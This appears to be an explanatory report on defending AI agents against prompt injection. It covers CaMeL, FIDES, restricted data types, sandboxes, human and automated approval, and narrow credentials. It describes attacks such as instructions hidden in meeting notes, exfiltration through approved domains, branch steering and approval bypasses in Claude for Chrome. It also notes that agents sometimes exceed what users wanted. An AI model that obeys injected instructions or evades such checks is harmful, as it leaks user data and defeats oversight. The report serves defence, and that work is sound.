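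OWASP's "least agency" principle covers an agent's autonomy as well as its access. As Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* paraphrases it, an agent should have no more of either than its work reasonably requires. ReversingLabs reports that OWASP also moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. That ranking reflects expert judgement rather than a count of accidents.

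Agents can also repeat one mistake across many companies, because many companies use the same few coding agents, which tend to solve the same problem in the same way. Agents posted confidential screenshots in public repositories at more than 300 organisations before anyone reported it, whereas one developer with the same idea would have caused a leak at one company.

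## Can the software around the model contain a misled agent?

Software can partly contain a misled agent by refusing certain tool calls or by limiting which files and networks the agent can reach. Neither method depends on the model noticing an attack. Like David C, Microsoft advises developers to assume that the model may be misled. The best-known design based on this assumption is CaMeL, from the 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Debenedetti and colleagues.

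### How CaMeL works

CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. One model, the planner, decides which tools to use but never reads untrusted text. Another model, the reader, handles the untrusted text but has no tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses the example of an employee who wants to send Bob a document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

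1. The planner reads the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_reader("document Bob asked for", notes)
document = get_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and records where they came from.
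3. The reader finds the address and the document's name in the notes. The interpreter accepts the address only if it has the format of an email address.
4. The interpreter marks both values as derived from the notes, since anyone who could edit the notes may have influenced them. The planner never sees either value.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that the recipient must be an address the company already trusts. If Bob's address isn't on the list, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the employee.

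Suppose the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward the employee's mailbox. The program has no step that forwards mail, and the reader can't add one. An attacker might instead get the reader to return the attacker's own address as Bob's. The CaMeL paper pointed out that the dual-LLM pattern would then send the document to the attacker. CaMeL stops the email at step 5.

The interpreter can also record who may read each value, and block a document from being sent to anyone else. Hardy's compiler had no way to pass the operating system information about whose authority was behind a file name, and these records supply that kind of information. They also make it easier to protect an agent with many connectors. The expanded support agent had 60 paths from an outsider's text to its three outbound channels. Well-written policies on those three channels could cover all 60 paths, provided the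 interpreter tracks every value correctly.

### What the protection costs

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 tasks in simulated workplaces and other settings, and researchers plant instructions in what the agent reads. An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). None of the attacks that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output, which made each task more expensive.

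*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a later test in which CaMeL's policies caused a much larger drop in completed tasks. The test used AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and two newer models. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each model, about half its rate with the policies off. This doesn't conflict with the 77%, which covers all of AgentDojo and a different model. But some banking tasks ask the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies, which a strict policy forbids. TypeGuard, another system with similar policies, completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks with the policies off and 8 when its developers turned them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

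CaMeL still provides a good deal of protection with its policies turned off. Garby and colleagues paired each banking task with nine attacks and found that 97 of the 144 pairs needed a tool call that the planner's program would not normally contain. Only the other 47 needed policies to block them. One task was an exception because it told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that would run whichever tool the file named, which gave control back to the file's author.

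CaMeL's users must also write its policies and keep them up to date, which Debenedetti and colleagues list among its main limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds it hard to write access rules for Amazon's cloud and is nervous about asking ordinary users to do something similar. The agent keeps interrupting its user for permission if the policies are too strict, and attacks get through if they are too loose.

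The interpreter's tracking can also have gaps. Suppose a program mustn't reveal whether a customer's balance is high. CaMeL blocks an email that the program would send only if the balance is high, because sending it would reveal the answer. But the program could start with a public value of "high" and change it to "low" only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter doesn't mark the value as secret and lets a later step send it. Garby and colleagues found a similar gap in the software that retries failed programs, which could reveal a secret one yes-or-no answer at a time.

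An attacker would usually struggle to exploit these gaps, because the planner writes the program before the agent reads anything untrusted. But if an employee pastes a stranger's text into the request, CaMeL would treat that text as the employee's own words, and its planner would read it.

Garby and colleagues built an agent with machine-checked proofs that its tracking has no such gaps. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. It avoids much of the usual drop in completed tasks by letting the planner "endorse" an untrusted value, which means approving it in advance for use in a particular step. Without this option, the agent completed noticeably fewer tasks.

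Most of these results come from tests against fixed sets of attacks. Researchers had tested the 12 defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later broke in the same way. Narisetty and colleagues argue that confidence in the newer designs is therefore premature. They tested one of these designs, Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is mildly encouraging, but they used a small model and only one handwritten adaptive attack.

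### Passing only numbers and fixed choices

CaMeL's planner can't change its plan based on what the reader learns. That makes it hard to build a bug-fixing agent, because the planner would have to fix a bug without knowing what the report said. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets some information through, but only as whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, or choices from a list the developer wrote in advance, so an attacker can't pass along a sentence such as "forward the mailbox".

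Willison describes an earlier, simpler example in which an agent must send this month's invoices to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is relevant. Malicious text in a file could cause that file to be sent to accounts, but couldn't change the recipient.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each with and without the protection:

| Agent and test | What the reader could pass on | Tasks completed, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
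|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, on WebShop | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling, on simulated emails | Meeting times from a fixed list | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing, on part of SWE-bench Lite | File and line numbers, and fixed categories | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The researchers used simple, fixed attacks, but the zeros they measured also follow from the design. A supplier who emails the scheduling agent can pick any of its one-hour slots but can't ask to see the rest of the calendar.

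The shopping and scheduling agents performed as well as before because a few numbers or times contain nearly everything they need. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes, probably because developers explain bugs in sentences that don't reduce to a category and a line number. The researchers recovered some of that loss by having a planner write three possible fixes and a model that had read the bug report choose one by number. A malicious report could then at most influence which of the three the agent tried. Finding a suitable set of fields still took considerable testing, which a company would have to repeat for each new kind of task.

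The scheduling agent also copies a description of the meeting into the user's calendar without reading it. This is safe for that agent during that task. But a stranger wrote the description, and if another agent reads the calendar the next day, it sees the description as ordinary text, just as it would a saved note, unless the software still marks it as untrusted.

### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

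An employee may ask an agent to buy a product without knowing that the shop will email a login code halfway through. A planner that had to write the whole program at the start might leave out the step for fetching the code. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning, so a defence can do well on that benchmark by sticking to its original plan.

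AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. All of them require replanning, and in each the agent must follow at least one legitimate instruction that it finds along the way. These are some of the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

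CaMeL's 0% attack success rate means little here because it completed no tasks and so had few chances to do harm. DRIFT completed more tasks because it can revise its initial plan as it works, but it still completed only a little over half as many as the undefended agent. SecAlign, which was trained to resist injections, completed 55.0% of tasks, and 9.0% of attacks on it succeeded.

CaMeL's score of zero may exaggerate the problem. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark, left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, which removed one of CaMeL's ways of handling a doubtful step. They attribute the zero to CaMeL's fixed plan, which is plausible when every task needs replanning, but an office assistant that mostly does predictable jobs would lose much less.

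A planner can cover more possibilities by writing a program with many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the windows that will appear can't be predicted. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. So planning in advance can work in a much less predictable setting, but with a large loss of performance.

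### False values in permitted places

More branches give an attacker more to choose from. A program for browsing the web might include a step that closes any cookie notice. If an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the agent may click on it and end up on the attacker's website. The attacker has made the agent take a branch that the planner had already approved, without adding any instructions. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

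A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click is just a pair of screen coordinates, so a policy has much less information to check. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues tested 74 branch steering attacks. The attacks succeeded 67 times (90.5%) against an ordinary agent and 65 times (87.8%) against the adapted CaMeL, which keeps the planner away from the screen. That separation works well against injected instructions but made almost no difference here.

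Zingrillo and colleagues then built COBRA, which sets limits in advance on the values and destinations each branch may use. The branch for cookie notices, for example, might lack permission to open another website. COBRA reduced attack success to zero, with 97% utility on tasks without an attack. The same team designed the attacks and the defence, so these results need an independent test.

False values are harder to stop when the user has asked the agent to rely on them. In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent, the agent followed the user's instruction to read a file and pay as the file directed, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents. The CaMeL paper describes the same case and excludes it from the attacks CaMeL aims to stop. Tracking can establish that an account number came from the file, but not whether the number is right. The company has to check that against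 another source.

Restricted data types have the same limit. The shopping agent uses the median review score, so one malicious review hardly affects it, but a seller who writes most of the reviews can set the median. Jacob and colleagues don't claim to prevent this kind of deception. A company can limit the harm by choosing the fields carefully, since a false meeting time wastes an hour while a false account number may cost a month's payments.

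### Sandboxes and approved destinations

Coding agents are hard to control one call at a time because a single shell command can do almost anything, so their makers also rely on sandboxes. According to Claude Code's documentation, the operating system applies the sandbox's restrictions to every program that a command starts. A separate program outside the sandbox handles network connections and allows only approved domains.

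Goel rates sandboxing highly for security but writes that it can't prevent prompt injection on its own and may block legitimate work. Limiting an agent's reach has become more important, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), because the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Anthropic would have refused to grant that access a year earlier. Better training makes failures rarer, but the possible damage from each one grows with the agent's access.

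Anthropic points out, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that if a credential never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can steal it. Software outside the sandbox can attach the credential to approved requests. A misled agent could still misuse the credential through those requests, but the attacker couldn't take it and use it elsewhere.

Approved destinations are a common weakness in sandboxes. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a sandbox that could connect to Anthropic's own servers. According to InfoQ (2026), someone outside the company reported that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network check allowed the upload because the data went to an approved domain. Anthropic now uses a filter that accepts only the credential issued for the current session, so the agent can't log in to someone else's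 account.

EchoLeak and ReLeak also sent data out through services the company already trusted. A list of approved domains is a poor defence when anyone can open an account on one of them. A developer's agent usually needs GitHub, for example, but a sandbox that allowed GitHub would not have stopped agents from publishing confidential screenshots there. Claude Code's filter checks the site's name and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish an ordinary code update from a stolen file. A tighter rule would specify the account and the permitted operations as well as the domain.

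Sandboxes can also have ordinary bugs, like the one behind ReLeak's code attack. In October 2026, researchers reported that a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product, could let an agent send data outside its approved networks (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). Once a company finds bugs like these, it can fix them without changing the model.

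### What has reached products

Sandboxes are already common in products. Codex and Claude Code both have them, and Microsoft is adding containers for agents to Windows, as InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes. Designs that track data have made less progress, but in May 2026 Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, gained one called FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) developed. The feature is experimental, and developers have to turn it on.

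FIDES gives each piece of content two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for how confidential it is. When a tool combines several pieces, the result gets the strictest label of each kind:

- trust(result) = untrusted if any input is untrusted
- confidentiality(result) = the highest confidentiality of any input

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts public bug reports. A malicious report gets the agent to read a file of secrets and post them in a public comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but then treats everything the agent has read as private, so it blocks the comment. It would also block the agent from changing the project's files after reading the report. FIDES is similar to Meta's Rule of Two, but it checks each call as the agent works.

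FIDES's planner chooses one action at a time, so it doesn't need a complete plan at the start. By default, FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner and has a second model process it, as CaMeL does. Developers can instead let the planner read the text directly and rely on the labels alone, which makes the agent simpler to build but easier to mislead.

Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention Copilot, so the ReLeak flaws that Cato reported that summer aren't evidence against FIDES. FIDES does have known limitations. Once an agent reads one untrusted bug report, FIDES treats the rest of the run as untrusted and may block harmless work, unless the developer explicitly removes the report. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats everything the tool returns as trusted and public. Microsoft is asking developers whether it should reverse that default.

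## Do human approval and narrower credentials limit the damage, and who must supply them?

When a policy can't determine whether an action is safe, CaMeL and similar designs prompt the user for approval, so they depend on the user reading the prompt. A narrow credential limits the agent even when nobody is paying attention, because the receiving system rejects whatever the credential doesn't cover. But a company that deploys an agent usually can't make the agent's credentials as narrow as it would like, because that depends on the service that issues them.

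### What a person needs to see

Suppose a support employee's agent displays the message "Issue refund?" The employee can't judge the request without the order number, the amount and the account that will receive the money. Knowing what led to the request would also help, since a customer's complaint about a broken kettle is a better reason for a refund than a line in an attached document.

Confirmation messages can easily leave these details out. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the July 2026 revision of MCP, which lets a connector ask the user a question partway through a tool call. The sample message is "Delete 3 files?", with no file names. It only illustrates the format, but a user who approved that message in a real product would not know which files would be deleted.

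The revision also allows connectors to ask questions only while they are handling a request that the user or the agent started. This makes unexpected questions rarer, but if an injected instruction led the agent to make the request, the question will still appear at a plausible moment.

### How carefully people check

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which may mean they read plans more closely than prompts. But people also reject plans because they want something built differently.

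Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. While the testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

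Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have reduced the number that got through only from 116 to 110.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers risked little because they weren't working on their own projects. Developers would probably refuse more often if a command targeted their own live database. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because developers often see dozens of prompts in a day.

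Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some time turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Automated approval

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the riskier actions instead of the user. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

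The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. An instruction hidden in a web page therefore can't reach the reviewer directly. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

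In Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

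Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts worked on any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with no permission checks. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative. Its automated reviewer reduced the success rate of attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

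Auto mode is therefore probably safer than a tired person clicking through prompts, but not safer than a careful one. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Switching approvals off

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that can act on websites where its user is logged in. In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security reported that other extensions could start some of its tasks by imitating a user's click (The Hacker News, 2026). The tasks came from a fixed list of nine, three of which read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar. An attacker would first need a malicious extension with access to Claude's website installed in the victim's browser.

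By default, Claude for Chrome asks before it acts, so the user would see an approval box for a task they hadn't started. If the user had selected "Act without asking", the task would run without approval. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with approvals off.

The approval box in this case protects against a flaw in the extension's code, so users would still need it even if the model resisted every injected instruction. But it works only if the user notices that they didn't ask for the task. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* reports a warning from Zenity Labs researchers that people may get used to granting the extension permission without reading the details.

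### One refund, three credentials

Suppose a customer asks a shop to refund £40 for order 1042, and an employee has an agent deal with it. The shop has 50,000 orders that it could refund, at an average of £40 each, and this employee is responsible for 3,000 of them. What a misled agent could do depends on the credential:

| Credential | What it permits | What a misled agent could refund |
|---|---|---|
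| Shared service account | Reading and refunding any order | 50,000 orders, worth £2 million |
| The employee's full delegated token | Everything the employee can do in the order system | 3,000 orders, worth £120,000 |
| Short-lived token for this task | Reading order 1042 and refunding up to £40 to the original card, once, within ten minutes | One order, worth £40 |

The first two credentials also let the agent read other customers' names, addresses and purchases. With the third, an attacker who got the agent to send out everything it could read would get only one order, whose contents they would already know if they were the customer.

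The task token doesn't stop the agent from refunding £40 to a customer who never returned the kettle. The token's limits also have to come from software the agent can't influence. If the agent could request a token for any order, an attacker would only need to get it to name a different order. The shop's software could instead take the order number from the page where the customer logged in and opened the request.

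Giving a token a short lifetime mainly protects against theft, because a stolen token soon stops working. It does much less against a misled agent, which can use the token immediately. Even a thief may not need long, as in the Salesloft Drift breach. For this refund, limiting the token to one order therefore matters more than limiting it to ten minutes.

### Why narrow tokens are rare

A service describes what a token permits through "scopes", which usually name a kind of operation. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives the example "files:write", which permits changes to files without specifying which files. To issue the refund token, a payment service would need scopes that can limit it to one order, a maximum amount and a single use, and it would have to check all three limits on every call. A company that uses the service can't add these scopes and checks from outside.

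The agent's software often doesn't know which scopes to request either. The same application may connect to services as different as a calendar and a payment system, and its developer can't know what every service's scopes mean. If an MCP connector doesn't specify what a request needs, the rules therefore direct the application to ask for every scope the connector lists. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. When a connector does this, an application that follows the rules can end up with a token that covers all of them.

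Narrow tokens can also make approval fatigue worse. If an employee has to approve a new permission for each refund an agent makes, the employee will soon approve them without reading. The same guidance lets connectors request related scopes together to reduce approvals, though this makes the token broader. A company can avoid the trade-off by having software issue the token automatically when a request meets fixed rules, such as a refund under £50 on a recent order.

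MCP has no standard way for a service to require a fresh login before a sensitive action, according to the identity company WorkOS. A payment service therefore needs its own method of confirming that the employee is still at the keyboard. Requesting another scope instead would give the agent more privileges.

### What MCP's authorization rules add

Under the current MCP rules, a token must name the connector it is for, and a connector must reject tokens meant for any other. Someone who steals a calendar connector's token therefore can't use it at a payment connector. Connectors also must not pass the tokens they receive to other services.

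An application should start with few scopes and ask for more when a connector refuses a request. It then asks for its old scopes together with the new ones:

new request = scopes already requested ∪ scopes needed now

For example, an agent might start the day with permission to read orders. At 10:00 it gains permission to issue refunds, and at 11:00 to change customers' addresses. At noon, a malicious ticket could lead the agent to misuse all three permissions, even if it only needed to look up an order. When the application requests a new scope, it requests the old ones again so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other work. But the procedure has no step for giving up a scope when a task ends, so the token gets broader as the agent does more kinds of work.

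Authorization is also optional in MCP. Connectors that run on the user's own computer and communicate directly with the application are meant to take their credentials from the machine's settings instead of following MCP's authorization rules. A coding agent's commands may be able to read those credentials.

The Model Context Protocol's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which became stable in June 2026, lets a company decide centrally which connectors its staff can use. An employee logs in once through the company's identity provider, the service that manages staff logins, and the connectors approved for that employee's role then connect automatically (Model Context Protocol, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, 2026). Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Anthropic, Figma and Linear were among the other early adopters.

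This gives the security team one place to grant and withdraw access, and makes it harder for staff to connect a personal account by mistake. But the extension controls only who can connect and with what scope. It doesn't check individual actions afterwards, according to InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026). It also works only when the identity provider, the application and the connector all support it.

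Automatic connection may increase the risk from combined privileges. If an administrator approves ten connectors for the sales department, every salesperson's agent may get all ten at first login, including ones they would never have set up. The administrator then has to review the ten as a combination.

### Who can fix what

No single party controls the whole path from an injected instruction to a harmful action:

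| Who | What they can fix | What they can't fix alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often the model follows injected text | Excess permissions that a customer grants |
| Connector author | Which tools exist, which scopes they request and how the connector handles tokens | A service that issues only broad tokens |
| Service provider | How narrow its tokens are, and whether it checks the values in each call | An agent that misuses a permission it needs |
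| Deploying company | Which connectors an agent combines, whose account it uses and which actions need approval | Flaws in the model or in other companies' software |

A developer that also makes the agent, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, controls the default approval settings too.

The deploying company usually suffers the loss, but it depends on the other three. It has little information about them, since most developers in the AI Agent Index published no safety results for their agents. When a service issues only broad tokens, the company's one good option is to keep the token in a small program of its own, which accepts only requests such as "refund this order, up to £40" and checks them before passing them on. The agent never holds the token. The company has to write and protect that program, but conventional software with one job is much easier to test than an agent.

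Responsibility is harder to settle when a vendor considers the behaviour intended. Manifold also found that Claude for Chrome could start with approvals off if its side panel's URL contained a certain setting. A warning appeared only after the session had begun. Anthropic closed this report as informative, arguing that only the extension sets this option, and only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. Manifold replied that another bug could let an attacker set it, and wanted the extension to always start in the mode that asks for approval.

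Both have a point. The Hacker News confirmed that the setting existed but found no way to exploit it remotely, so it wasn't a working attack by itself. But the imitated clicks showed that the extension could mistake another program's action for the user's, which makes a second barrier more valuable. Anthropic had a different reason for closing the report about the clicks. An earlier report already covered the underlying problem and remained open "pending a complete fix". Neither issue had a patch by 14 July.

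ServiceNow took a similar position in its dispute with AppOmni over agents that recruit one another. A vendor can reasonably leave a risky option to its customers if they choose it knowingly, but the risky settings were ServiceNow's defaults. Anthropic's argument depends on whether anything other than the user's choice can turn approvals off.

### Official advice and binding duties

The most detailed official guidance came in May 2026 from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Many companies already go against this advice by using assistants that can search a senior manager's mailbox.

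The agencies recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. They suggest ranking actions by likely impact and by how easily someone could reverse them. Deleting critical records would need approval, for example, and a request to delete logs would wait until a person had reviewed it. This approach fits the evidence on approval fatigue only if it produces a few important prompts a day rather than hundreds. The agencies also advise regularly testing whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including human review. A company could test human review much as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing staff a fake dangerous request that does nothing if they approve it.

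The agencies go further than MCP on credentials. They recommend replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends, and withdrawing extra privileges as soon as a sub-task ends. An application that follows MCP's procedure for adding scopes would keep those privileges. The agencies also want each agent to have its own identity and keys, so that a company can tell agents' actions apart and cut off one agent without stopping the rest.

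The guidance has separate advice for developers, vendors and operators of agents, but none for an outside service, such as a payment company, that issues the credentials an agent uses but didn't build the agent. Such a service is best placed to supply task-limited tokens.

All of this is advice, with no penalty for ignoring it. The same is true of two US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) documents that the agencies recommend, one on managing AI risk and the other on checking every request to a system. The UK government's code of practice for AI cyber security is voluntary too. MCP's rules use the word "must", but a developer who breaks them has only failed to follow a technical standard.

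Companies' existing legal duties still apply when they use agents. In the European Union, for example, data protection law requires a company to protect personal data with appropriate security, whether an employee or an agent handles it. The law doesn't specify task-limited tokens or approval prompts, so the company must decide which measures are appropriate and be ready to defend that choice after a breach.
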